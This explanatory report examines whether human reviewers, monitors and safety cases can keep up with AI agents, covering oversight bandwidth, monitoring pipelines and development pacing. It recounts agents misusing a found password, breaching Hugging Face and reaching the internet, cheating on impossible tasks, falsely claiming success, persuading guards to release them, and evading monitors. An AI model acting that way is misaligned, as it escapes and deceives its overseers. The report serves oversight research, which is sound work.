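The assumed working speed, at least, is plausible. The same endnotes report one agency's estimate that a terabyte holds about 112 million pages. At that rate, 10 cabinets would contain 56,000 pages, or 224 pages a day over 250 working days. At 300 words a page, a reviewer would need 4.7 hours a day just to read them. The Board's employees would work at a similar pace to the 100 reviewers above.

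Paper backlogs are much more manageable. In 2012 the National Archives had about 400 million pages older than 25 years waiting for processing, which would take about 7,100 person-years if each person processed 56,000 pages a year. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Defense Department has a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages, which would take 2,500 person-years at the same rate. These are different collections, so the smaller number doesn't show progress. But 500 people could clear the Defense Department's backlog in five years if nothing were added to it, whereas an agency that produces a petabyte every 18 months would never catch up.

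Officials have turned to automation instead of mass hiring. In an August 2026 notice described by Lawrence, the Air Force called the "manual, human-intensive" process for classifying information "incompatible" with the volume and speed of digital data. In October the deputy defence secretary ordered a small trial of the Air Force's AI tools within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which designated officials have historically made. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported in November that the department was introducing a new system to manage its growing volume of classified material.

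Other agencies are also exploring automated review. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a CIA demonstration of automated declassification tools and a research laboratory's tests of AI on real data. US Customs and Border Protection planned to have AI recommend what to black out when answering public-records requests and have employees review the result, according to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*.

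Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research group, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human mislabelling. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from many releases.

In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board found that human declassification reviewers routinely kept information secret without considering whether releasing it would do harm. By contrast, reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied approved more and more code without comment. Incentives may explain much of the difference. A declassifier can get into trouble for releasing a secret but rarely for withholding a harmless memo, while an engineer who holds up a change annoys the colleague waiting for it. People reviewing what enters or leaves an AI company's isolated system would probably have incentives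 closer to the engineer's, unless the company protected them from pressure to approve.

Refusing too much also does harm. Lauren Harper argues in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that excessive secrecy and a broken declassification system deprive the public and lawmakers of insight into what the government does.

### The oracle proposal

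In 2012, before today's agents existed, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They had in mind a system far more intelligent than people, whose goals might be badly wrong.

The oracle's makers could isolate it physically and allow only text to come out. They could reset it after each question so that it couldn't carry out a plan over several answers, or ask several oracles the same question and compare the replies. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

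The main objection is that an isolated system can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. An answer is useful only if it changes what somebody does, so an oracle that gives useful answers has effects outside even if its hardware is perfectly sealed. It might persuade a reader to release it, or give her plans for a machine that does more than she realises. Even an honest forecast can cause the harm it predicts. If an oracle predicts a run on a bank and the forecast gets out, customers may rush to withdraw their money.

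In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, began informally testing whether a confined AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in text conversations with volunteers who played its guard, and by his account persuaded three of five to let him out. He never published the conversations, and the guards knew that releasing him would do no real harm, so the results are weak evidence about what trained reviewers would do, though they show that some confident people change their minds.

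In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two responses to the objection. In the first, a random event decides whether people see each answer. They usually do, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally nobody reads the answer, and a program later scores it against the facts. For example, the oracle might predict next week's wheat price and be rewarded for accuracy only if nobody had read the prediction. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing readers.

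This approach works only for questions whose answers a program can score without human help. It also requires the oracle to optimize only its reward for the current question, which is hard to confirm in a system that people don't trust.

The second design limits the oracle to choosing from a list that people wrote in advance. A choice among 1,000 options conveys about 10 bits of information, while a 2,000-word answer conveys about 12,000, based on Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English. A choice from a list can be wrong or misleading, but it can't contain an argument or a hidden program. A major drawback is that the oracle can never suggest an option people hadn't thought of. The bits also add up over many questions, which is one reason to reset the system between them.

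The objection matters less when readers can check the oracle's answer without trusting it. Suppose the oracle finds two large prime numbers whose product is a known 600-digit number. A computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, and persuasive wording in the answer can't change the result. Advice about which research to pursue is more dangerous because readers have to rely on its reasoning.

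### Limits on how much can leave

Security researchers have also proposed limits on outgoing data to prevent the theft of model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. For the fifth level, they recommended fully isolated networks for work on the weights and physical limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave.

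Such limits are useful because weights are large and most legitimate results are small. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. The 100 reviewers can read about 51 megabytes of plain text a day. If a company let no more than that leave each day, a thief would need about 27 years to steal the weights, even using the whole allowance. Hiding the weights in normal-looking text would take much longer, because readable text has little room for hidden data.

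A cap therefore gives some protection even if every reviewer misses the theft. It also makes the reviewers' job possible by limiting in advance how much they have to review, however many agents there are. Researchers would have to choose what was worth sending, much as data transfer agents do.

A size limit isn't enough, since nobody can read 51 megabytes of compressed data. The company would also need something like the DSS rule that files leave only in simple formats. Even then, a size limit does little to protect small secrets, since a password takes up a few bytes and dangerous instructions might fit on one page.

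Companies that serve the public can't set the cap so low. A service that produced 100 billion tokens a day would send out almost 9,000 times as much text as the 100 reviewers could read. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the rate of outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights, but such a limit has to be high enough to let the answers to customers through.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, describes a defense against a thief who hides weights in those answers. A trusted computer repeats some of the model's work from the same prompt and checks whether the model would have written the same words. Because results differ slightly between computers, a thief can still hide a little data. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the amount of data a thief could send by more than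 99.5 percent, so a theft would take over 200 times as long. The check works without anyone reading the answers, but it would not detect a harmful answer that the model wrote normally.

### Which uses fit the rule?

People could approve everything for some uses, provided that few items cross the boundary and each is short and easy to check:

| Use | What would cross | Could people approve all of it? |
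|---|---|---|
| Solving an equation | A few lines | Yes, by trying the solution |
| Proving a theorem | One paper | Yes, but judging it may take months or years |
| Designing a drug | A chemical formula | They could read it, but only trials would show whether it was safe |
| Planning research | A few pages | They could read it, but might struggle to judge it |
| Writing code with agents | Requests, downloads and finished code | Only for small, self-contained jobs |
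| Answering the public | Every question and answer | No |
| Pre-training on web text | Trillions of tokens | No |

The drug and the research plan are short but hard to check. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned choices may be harder to notice in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks. An agent might propose a safety experiment that would waste a year, and a reviewer could read the proposal in ten minutes and see nothing wrong.

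Coding agents cross their boundaries too often for people to approve every crossing. In OpenAI's Codex snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission to go beyond the sandbox. If the agents behind Anthropic's billion monthly decisions asked at the same rate, which is only a guess, people would receive 72 million requests a month. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 9,500 people six hours every working day, and the agents would have to wait for each answer. A company could reduce requests by giving an agent all its files at the start and reviewing one finished change at the end. This works better for small repairs than for work that needs new software packages or live services along the way.

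Public assistants are even further from meeting the rule. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. If each answer had 200 words, reading just the answers would take almost six million reviewers, and users would have to wait for replies they now get in seconds.

Live assistance can work in an isolated system if the users are inside the boundary too. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) describes a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft put on a network only the US government could reach. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. The model could read their files but not learn from them, so a secret in one person's question could not enter the model and turn up in another person's answer. Nobody had to approve each reply, because the people reading it were already allowed on the network. An answer taken off the network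 would presumably have to go through the same review as any other file.

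## Can AI assistance and machine-checked proof make human review go further?

Most agents cross their boundaries too often for people to approve every crossing, but an AI system can help reviewers by picking out the few transcripts worth reading, shortening them, or pointing out mistakes in them. For some results, mainly in mathematics, an ordinary program can check the work, so no person has to follow it step by step.

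### How a case reaches a person at OpenAI

Suppose an agent is taking a test in which it has to speed up a program. It finds a password in a log file and uses it to enter another machine. From the accounts in Diario TI and NDTV Profit, OpenAI's monitoring system of October 2026 should handle the case roughly like this:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the numbers the model computes as it writes. They are cheap enough to run on every token.
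2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It sees the same context as the agent, so it can notice that nobody gave the agent the password.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in a sandbox to test what happened. One kind of investigator looks for incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records. These could show that the agent entered the machine even if it never mentioned doing so.
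5. A high-priority alert goes to the security and training teams, typically within 15 minutes.

Each step uses more computing power per case than the one before, but handles fewer cases.

Often no one is on call to respond to an alert. Diario TI reports that false alarms make it impractical for OpenAI to keep alerts on around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts about frontier training can reach staff at any hour. Others go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal coding agents. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the hours in which agents can run, so most problems would arise when nobody was due to receive an alert. In late October OpenAI was still building a safeguard to pause the work automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

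Automated reading is also useful after a safeguard fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that had switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological content. To find out what got through, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. At 20 minutes each, one person could read all 1,197 in ten weeks. This was a good use of AI because otherwise nearly all of the chats would have gone unread, but the number of flags doesn't show how many dangerous chats the model missed.

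Outsiders have tested OpenAI's system once, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks examining the version in use until July 21, before the expansion. According to Diario TI, they found several ways for activity to escape the monitor, and about 10 percent of the internal coding traffic it should have covered between May and July may have gone unreviewed. The test was a pilot, and OpenAI could redact what it considered confidential. The company says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

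### What the Hugging Face replay shows

When OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack, it found that its expanded monitoring system would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI said the warning would have left time to step in "well before our models were able to access external services", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

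The replay is a sensible check that an old failure would not happen again. It is much weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle the next incident than a prospective test, in which a developer stops changing its monitors and someone else then stages problems their designers haven't seen.

One reason is that OpenAI's engineers expanded the system because of this attack and already knew what it looked like. They may never have tuned the monitors to these records, but they would probably have kept working on the system if it had missed the attack.

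It is also a single case, and a monitor that caught only a third of such incidents would have had a one in three chance of catching this one. But if monitors caught 20 out of 20 unfamiliar staged incidents, their recall on incidents of that kind would very likely be at least 86 percent.

A replay of known misconduct also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every session would pass. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know how many alerts the same settings produce on an ordinary day, because staff would ignore the alerts or switch them off if there were too many.

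Finally, a recording can't show what people would do with the alert. Staff let the evaluation continue after a warning on June 27. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. Staff might have responded the same way to an earlier alert from a better monitor.

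In the September incident, monitors flagged an agent's route to the internet within 15 minutes. This is better evidence because nobody had staged the incident or knew about it beforehand. But successes like this are easier to count than failures, because an incident that both monitors and people miss is never recorded.

New kinds of misconduct are the hardest to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole sessions after a model failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes finding such failures by having reasoning models study how users respond. For example, a user's complaint that an assistant deleted her file provides a clue even if nobody had thought to look for deleted files. This method would help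 less with agents that do research overnight, because no user is watching them.

### What a summary leaves out

Some transcripts are too long for a model to read at once, let alone a person. Recursive summarising means cutting the text into parts, summarising each part, then summarising the summaries until the result is short enough.

For example, a model could divide a 400,000-token transcript into 40 parts and summarize each in 500 tokens. The 40 summaries would total 20,000 tokens, which a second round could reduce to a single 500-token page. A person could read that page in less than two minutes, while reading the full transcript would take 21 hours.

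The page has room for one token in every 800, so the model has to select what matters, and it does so one part at a time. Suppose the agent that found a password read the log file in part 3 and entered the other machine in part 31. The two summaries might be "read the logs" and "connected to the server". Both would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the agent had used a password it wasn't given.

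If each round of summarising has a 90 percent chance of keeping any detail, a detail remains after two rounds 81 percent of the time. If the reader needs two such details to recognise the problem, and the model keeps or drops them independently, both remain 66 percent of the time. A summary may also repeat the agent's own description of its work, which is unreliable if the agent has done something wrong.

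Anthropic condenses flagged transcripts this way before people see them, but says in its August 2026 Risk Report that it did not evaluate this step extensively. Anthropic has also admitted that its monitoring is simple to disable, according to METR's October review of the report's misalignment section, which Pistillo and colleagues cite. Summaries can therefore omit details of monitored sessions, and they cannot cover sessions that ran with monitoring disabled. OpenAI has a similar gap, since it lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

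The loss from summarising would be easy to measure. A developer could take transcripts with known misconduct, give some reviewers the full text and others the summary, and compare how often each group noticed the problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest a related test for collections of research papers. One agent would condense the collection's findings into a few new papers, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those alone. The better its predictions, the less the new papers had left out. They propose this for future research and don't report trying it.

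### Do people find more errors with AI help?

An AI assistant can also write a critique that shows the reviewer where to look. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early example. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it, and the model learned from these descriptions. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

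Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a broader comparison that year, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Two of their examples show what made the difference:

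| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In experiments, people who were better than the AI at a task could usually tell when to overrule it, but people who were worse sometimes overruled correct answers. When an assistant surpasses its reviewer, adding the reviewer's judgement could therefore make the result less accurate. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few resembled a search for misconduct in a long transcript. In a more hopeful 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone.

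The best test of whether AI helps people find rare problems comes from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial split about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual practice. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the riskiest. The AI-supported group needed 44 percent fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in it, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

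The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers had missed. There were about 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was too small to establish an improvement, but the lighter workload did not appear to have reduced accuracy. AI developers have no equivalent result for transcripts, partly because an overlooked tumour is usually discovered within a few years, while an overlooked act of sabotage may not be.

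An assistant that has been told to favour a particular outcome may bias the reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which 86 percent of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how many would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how far the agents swayed people. Still, it suggests that reviewers should see the evidence, or at least an independent critique, before they read a recommendation from the agent whose work they are judging.

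### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, machine-checked proof can save reviewers much more work. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check each step. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no fault, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if the model that wrote the proof has blind spots or is deceptive.

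In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. If a mathematician needed a month to referee each one, the whole set would take about 60 person-years. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, the mathematician might need a day to check that the formal statement means what it should, about a twentieth of the time needed to referee it.

That day's work is essential because the kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, which can differ from what the author meant. In Lean's main mathematical library, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This is convenient for programming, but a formula with an unnoticed division by zero may not mean what a mathematician would expect. A theorem about all objects that meet two conditions is also trivially true if no object can meet both. A manuscript's introduction may also claim more than its formal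 theorem proves.

For the Navier–Stokes problem, human reviewers need to check exactly which statement has been proved. The official description by the mathematician Charles Fefferman lists four statements, and proving any one would settle the problem. Under two of them, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats at regular intervals. Under the other two, which allow an outside force, solutions can break down. A reader of OpenAI's result doesn't have to follow the 130 billion tokens behind it, but someone who understands fluids has to confirm that the formal theorem matches one of the four statements, including its conditions on the starting flow and the force.

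Proofs about software have the same weakness. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate groups of computers. The systems' developers had formally proved important parts correct. The researchers still found 16 bugs, caused by incomplete specifications, faults in the checking tools, or wrong assumptions about the software around the proven parts. They found no mistakes in the underlying protocols, so the proofs had worked in that sense, and a careful reviewer could now concentrate on the places where the remaining errors were.

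### Why most agent work can't have such a proof

To prove that a program is right, someone first has to write down what "right" means. This is harder than it sounds even for a program that sorts a list. If the specification says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also say that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

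Suppose an engineer asks an agent to "clean up this project". She wants it to remove unused code but keep a file that a colleague needs next month. It should also respect other people's passwords, leave the tests intact and report honestly on what it did. She couldn't list everything she would object to, and she might not know she objects to some changes until she sees them.

She can still specify part of the job. A program can check that the agent changed no test files, contacted only approved addresses and opened no password store. Each rule leaves the human reviewer one less thing to check, so she can spend her time on whether the changes were a good idea.

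Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success so that experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could define the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are difficult to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong, such as in deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether a future model will be safe.

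Much of the current evidence comes from the easier kind of task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, compared AI researchers with 28 people experienced in AI safety. The AI researchers worked on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated tools could measure. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

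### When better work is harder to review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated safety research could mislead people badly even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They reason that if developers reward work that human judges approve, training removes the errors that judges notice and leaves those they miss.

In an invented example, a model's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch only the obvious ones, so their recall is 80 percent. Training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones, leaving 8 and 18. The same reviewers now catch 8 of 26 errors, a recall of 31 percent. The work is better, and they miss 18 errors instead of 20, but because they see far fewer errors, they may conclude that almost none remain.

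Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later research might rest on concepts that people can't understand at all.

The other half of the argument is about how people combine results. If ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is false and misleads every study, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent, nearly 500,000 times as high. A reviewer who read each study separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

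Human scientists share assumptions too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most fields can tolerate such errors for a while, but a developer that wrongly declares a powerful model safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

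This is an argument about the future, not a measurement. Nobody has shown that AI-generated research contains more undetected errors than human research of the same kind, and many current errors are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that, 29 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Testers could measure these rates because the tasks were impossible, so any claim of success was false. The argument is also less worrying for ordinary code, where mistakes often show up in use and engineers can fix them.

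It applies more strongly to safety evaluations. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's released models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A developer who didn't already know which model was which would learn little from a clean result on those tests.

### Would different monitors share the same blind spots?

A monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent may miss the same problems. For example, both may have learned from similar text that a certain shortcut is normal, so the agent takes it and the monitor does not flag it. Adding more copies of that monitor would not help much.

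The usual reply is to use several different monitors, including older models, and to measure what they catch. The benefit depends on how often one monitor catches what another misses:

combined recall = recall of first monitor + (share it misses × share of those misses that the second catches)

If one monitor catches 90 percent of problems and a second catches 90 percent of the rest, together they catch 99 percent. If the second has nearly the same blind spots and catches only 10 percent of the rest, together they catch 91 percent. In both cases, the second monitor could catch 90 percent of all problems when tested alone. It also raises its own false alarms, so a poorly chosen second monitor can give reviewers a lot more to read for a gain of one percentage point.

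Evidence from ordinary question-answering tests is discouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, which supports using different suppliers, but the most accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

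Older models may have less in common with a new agent, but they are also likely to be weaker. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same family. Diario TI adds that part of this advantage came from instructions OpenAI had optimised for Sol, and that the company published no detection rates. Running Terra or Luna as well would be justified if they caught cases that Sol missed, but the comparison does not show whether they did.

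Monitors that look at different evidence seem more promising than several models reading the same transcript. Probes examine a model's internal activity, while network logs record what an agent's machine did, regardless of what the agent wrote. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes first and language models second. Anthropic's system did well against people trying to get dangerous information. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks, known tricks still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method. Both systems look for misuse by people, so their results are only indirect evidence about how well such monitors would catch agents that misbehave on their own.

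Evidence other than models' written reasoning is becoming more important because that reasoning is becoming less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that further declines would probably soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Reviewer models that all depend on written reasoning could get worse together.

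To avoid making this worse, OpenAI leaves a training attempt's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions. The drawback is that the model also keeps the reward for successful cheating, so someone still has to repair the grader that gave it.

Measuring recall is the most useful part of the reply because it doesn't require assuming that monitors fail independently. Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, planting failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see what the reviewers missed. A developer could test each of its other monitors on every problem the main one missed, and keep only the monitors that caught a worthwhile share. It would have to repeat the test for each new agent, since a result for Sol is weak evidence about a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

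## Should developers slow down until review catches up, and how would anyone know that it had?

Better monitors and AI assistance may not close the gap between what agents produce and what anyone can check. A developer could also close it by producing less, or by holding work back until there is evidence that someone would notice a serious problem. In autumn 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported versions of this idea.

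### Caps and checkpoints

Developers could cap agents' work at the amount reviewers can check. Naito proposes such caps for patent offices and similar institutions, because a cap stops the load from growing, while hiring only delays overload. In the earlier example, where work doubled every eight months, doubling the number of reviewers delayed overload by eight months. Also halving the annual growth rate would extend the delay to about 13 months. A fixed cap would prevent overload altogether, as long as the review time per item did not increase.

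A limit on the number of items would encourage people to submit bigger ones. Naito therefore scores each submission on features that software can count, and caps the total score. For agents, these features might include hours of running time, files changed and systems contacted.

The effect of a cap depends on what people have to read. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who each judge 120 transcripts a week, its agents produce 75 million transcripts a week, and its monitor flags 0.15 percent of them:

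| What people must read | Transcripts the agents may produce each week | Share of current activity |
|---|---|---|
| Every transcript | 12,000 | 0.016% |
| Every flagged transcript | 8 million | 11% |
| A random one in 10,000 | 120 million | No cut needed |

The first rule would practically close the company. The second is severe but imaginable, though a company could double its allowance by halving the number of flags, most easily by making the monitor less sensitive. The third rule requires no cut, but a random sample that small would rarely include anything unusual.

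The alternative is a checkpoint, where work stops until the developer has certain evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI said it was temporarily slowing scaling so that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security could stay ahead of the risks.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a significantly more capable model help improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. At Anthropic's current rate of 50 transcripts a week, people could read 100 transcripts in 14 days, or about 640 in 90. If the transcripts were chosen at random and none showed misconduct, it could still occur in up to 3 percent of sessions with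 a sample of 100, or 0.5 percent with a sample of 640. A waiting period also ends even if reviewers have learned nothing, unless someone has the power to extend it. Amodei's proposed law would give a qualified agency that power, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

On November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, among other measures, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a score of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if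 it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. It could therefore help developers judge when a model is capable enough to need stricter monitoring, but it doesn't measure whether that monitoring works.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A checkpoint needs a standard of evidence, and OpenAI has borrowed one, the safety case, from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is acceptably safe.

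OpenAI published its guidance on safety cases for RL training on September 29, 2026, nine days after one of its models in training reached the internet. The Indian Express reports that it has three parts:

- **Alignment.** Besides removing rewards for cheating, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers should have models from their frontier training runs attack the sandboxes and the infrastructure around them, after a safety analysis. The attacks should include every service the model could touch, such as the internet cache.
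- **Monitoring.** A live system with high recall should look for misaligned actions. Its most serious alerts should page someone on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm.

The guidance also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can tamper with them, for example in write-once storage, where records can't be changed or deleted. This matters when people review late, because an agent that misbehaved can't edit the transcript before someone reads it. It doesn't help if the agent kept its actions from being recorded.

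In such a case, a developer might claim that it would stop nearly all escape attempts during a run. Suppose tests show that its monitors cover 99 percent of the activity and catch 95 percent of staged attempts, and that its automatic stop works in 90 percent of drills. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the developer would stop only about 85 percent of attempts. The automatic stop has the lowest rate, so the developer should repair it before spending more on the monitors. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in the September incident, so a case that assumed it worked would have been wrong about a crucial step.

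OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Aircraft parts of the same design can be expected to behave similarly, but a model may behave differently after another month of training, and the evidence in its safety case may then be out of date.

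The guidance covers RL training but not the use of models inside the company or by the public. In November OpenAI described a broader process, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company said that its new processes included safety cases and that its new requirements slow releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the responsible team checks them.

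The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the guidance would be enough, but that fully implementing it would be "miles ahead of where we are today". The published accounts give no minimum recall for the monitors or for the people who read their alerts. Until OpenAI sets those minimums, outsiders can't tell what result would stop a run.

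### Why wait?

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the same amount of progress takes about half as long, which leaves reviewers less time to spare if they need a fixed number of weeks to get to know each new model.

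One reason to wait is that some mistakes can't be undone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the November 30 proposal that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. A few weeks of delay are worth accepting if the alternative is a permanent loss, but harder to justify if the risk is an embarrassing bug.

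The other main reason is that unread work becomes the basis of the next model. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle" in which each successor would also be more capable than the last, and so could do more damage. A problem found late would also cast doubt on every model built since, which is three generations if a company builds one every four months and finds the problem after a year.

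Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports a similar warning from OpenAI that as AI does more of the research, people may find that work hard to monitor or direct, and could lose practical control of how AI develops. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

### Why not wait?

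A company that slows down may fall behind its competitors. According to Anews, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei calls this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supports slowing down but calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

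Governments have been less willing to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article on Amodei's first essay, reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

It isn't clear how much a short delay costs. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a six-week delay. Share prices can rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

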